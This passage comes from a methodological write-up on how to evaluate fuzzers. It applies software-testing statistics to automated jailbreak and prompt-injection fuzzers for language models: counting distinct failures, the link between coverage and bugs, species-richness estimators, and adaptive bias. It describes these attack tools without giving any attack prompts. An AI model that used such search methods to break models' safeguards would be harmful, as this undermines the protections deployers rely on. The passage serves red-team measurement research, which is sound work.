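Counting distinct failures is the hardest rule to follow. Klees and colleagues grouped crashes by the bug fix that stopped them. A language model has no equivalent, because retraining it to refuse one attack changes its responses to many other prompts. Grouping failures by embedding, as in RoleFUZZER's evaluation, is more like grouping crashes by stack hash, a summary of which functions were running when the program crashed. Klees and colleagues found that a single bug produced about 46 stack hashes on average, and about 16% of the hashes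 from one bug also came from another. Clustering responses could also split one failure across several clusters or put different failures in the same cluster, so people should check a sample from each cluster.

### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Coverage is easier to count than distinct failures, so it would be a useful substitute if it predicted them. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether it does for software. They ran each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

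Within a program, coverage and bugs found had an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. But this mostly reflects change over the course of a run, when neither number can fall. When the researchers ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and separately by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. The fuzzer that covers the most code is therefore not reliably the one that finds the most bugs. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) also found a weaker relationship, with most correlations between line coverage and unique bugs below 0.60.

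Part of the disagreement comes from the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split a set of test programs in half many times, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and compared the rankings.

| Ranking on one half, compared with the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

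On FuzzBench, where bugs were sparse, coverage on half of the programs predicted how fuzzers ranked by bugs found on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, which has many known bugs, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. This comparison is a better argument for coverage than the 0.91 correlation, because it tests whether coverage predicts results on programs where it was not measured.

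The evidence for language models is less direct. The gains from RoleFUZZER's grid and from Ren and colleagues' combined coverage rule were each measured by comparing versions of a single tool, so neither result shows whether coverage can rank different tools.

The AutoPI experiments compared four attackers on Qwen3.6-35B. Their ranking by share of scenarios broken was nearly the reverse of their ranking by number of techniques that succeeded, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Four attackers are too few for a firm conclusion, and some had more compute for the technique counts. Still, the result is a reason not to use either number in place of the other.

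A study closer to the software studies would run several fuzzers on many models, then rank the fuzzers by coverage on half of the models and by distinct failures on the other half. The judge and the failure groups would have to be independent of the coverage measure, or the two rankings could agree because they share labels.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

A search that has found several types of failure may have missed others. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses methods from ecology to estimate how many. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest uses the rare species in the sample to estimate how many species remain unseen. In fuzzing, each test corresponds to one sampled insect, and the path or type of failure it produces corresponds to the insect's species.

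The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts:

```
chance that the next test shows a new species
    = species seen exactly once / number of tests
```

If 12 failure types each appeared once in 500 tests, the estimated chance that the next test finds a new type is 12/500, or 2.4%. At that rate, finding the next new type should take about 42 tests. The formula works because it measures the share of tests that would have found a new type if they had come last. This is true of 12 tests here, since for each of them the other 499 contain no example of the same type.

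Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which implies one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, which implies one new path per 1.3 million. AFL's display suggested the opposite, because the last new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours and 31 seconds old at 24 hours.

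A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, uses the species seen once and twice to estimate the total number:

```
estimated total = species found + (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)
```

Suppose a search has found 30 types of failure, with 12 seen once and 8 seen twice. The estimated total is 30 + 144/16 = 39, so the search has found about three quarters of them.

When a search finds no failures, the Good–Turing estimate still gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. To get this bound, the tester has to count harmless behaviours as species too. If 1,000 responses include no failures but 5 species that each appeared exactly once, the estimated bound is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The classification must never put a failure in the same species as a refusal, or the failure would not count as new.

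These estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. A low estimate from a fuzzer that rewrites 77 old templates is little evidence of whether an attacker with a new idea would succeed.

Judge errors can also distort the estimate. At a false positive rate of 2.71%, a judge would mark about 14 of 500 failed attacks as successes. If each looked like a new type of failure, they could account for all 12 types in the example. However, 12 responses are few enough for a tester to check by hand.

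Errors can also come from counting several units per test. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) found that the Good–Turing estimate can be much too high for code coverage. If one rare input reaches ten connected blocks, it adds ten to the number of units seen once, even though it is a single discovery. The same would happen if someone testing a language model gave each response several labels that usually occur together.

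### Why an adaptive search biases the estimate

The Good–Turing formula also assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption each time it adds a seed. In the toy program that crashes on "bad", no mutant can cause the crash until "baz" joins the pool, so an estimate based on the earlier tests would be too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that allow for it.

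The libjpeg-turbo run shows the effect on a forecast. After 10 minutes, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts in that run were within one percentage point. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues likewise warn that coverage feedback prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

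The bias can also make an estimate too high. Suppose a language model fuzzer first explores widely and finds 12 types of failure once each, then spends the rest of its budget on mutants of one successful template. Its next test is unlikely to find a new type of failure, but the formula still counts the 12 early discoveries.

FuzzLLM fits the assumption better than most language model fuzzers, because its judge's labels never affect which prompts come next. A tester could therefore apply the Good–Turing formula directly to its failure types. SABER, a related method for language models that Monteuuis and colleagues cite, uses a small number of attempts to predict how often an attack would succeed with many more. That helps estimate the risk from repeated attempts, but not the chance of finding a new type of failure.

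For an adaptive fuzzer, a simple remedy is to freeze the seed pool and the selection weights before making the estimate. The tester then draws a fresh random sample of mutants and counts the failure types that appear exactly once in it. This count may include types that the earlier search had already found, so the tester should also report how many of the types were new to the whole search. A final sample of 500 would use 1% of GPTFuzzer's budget of 50,000 queries.
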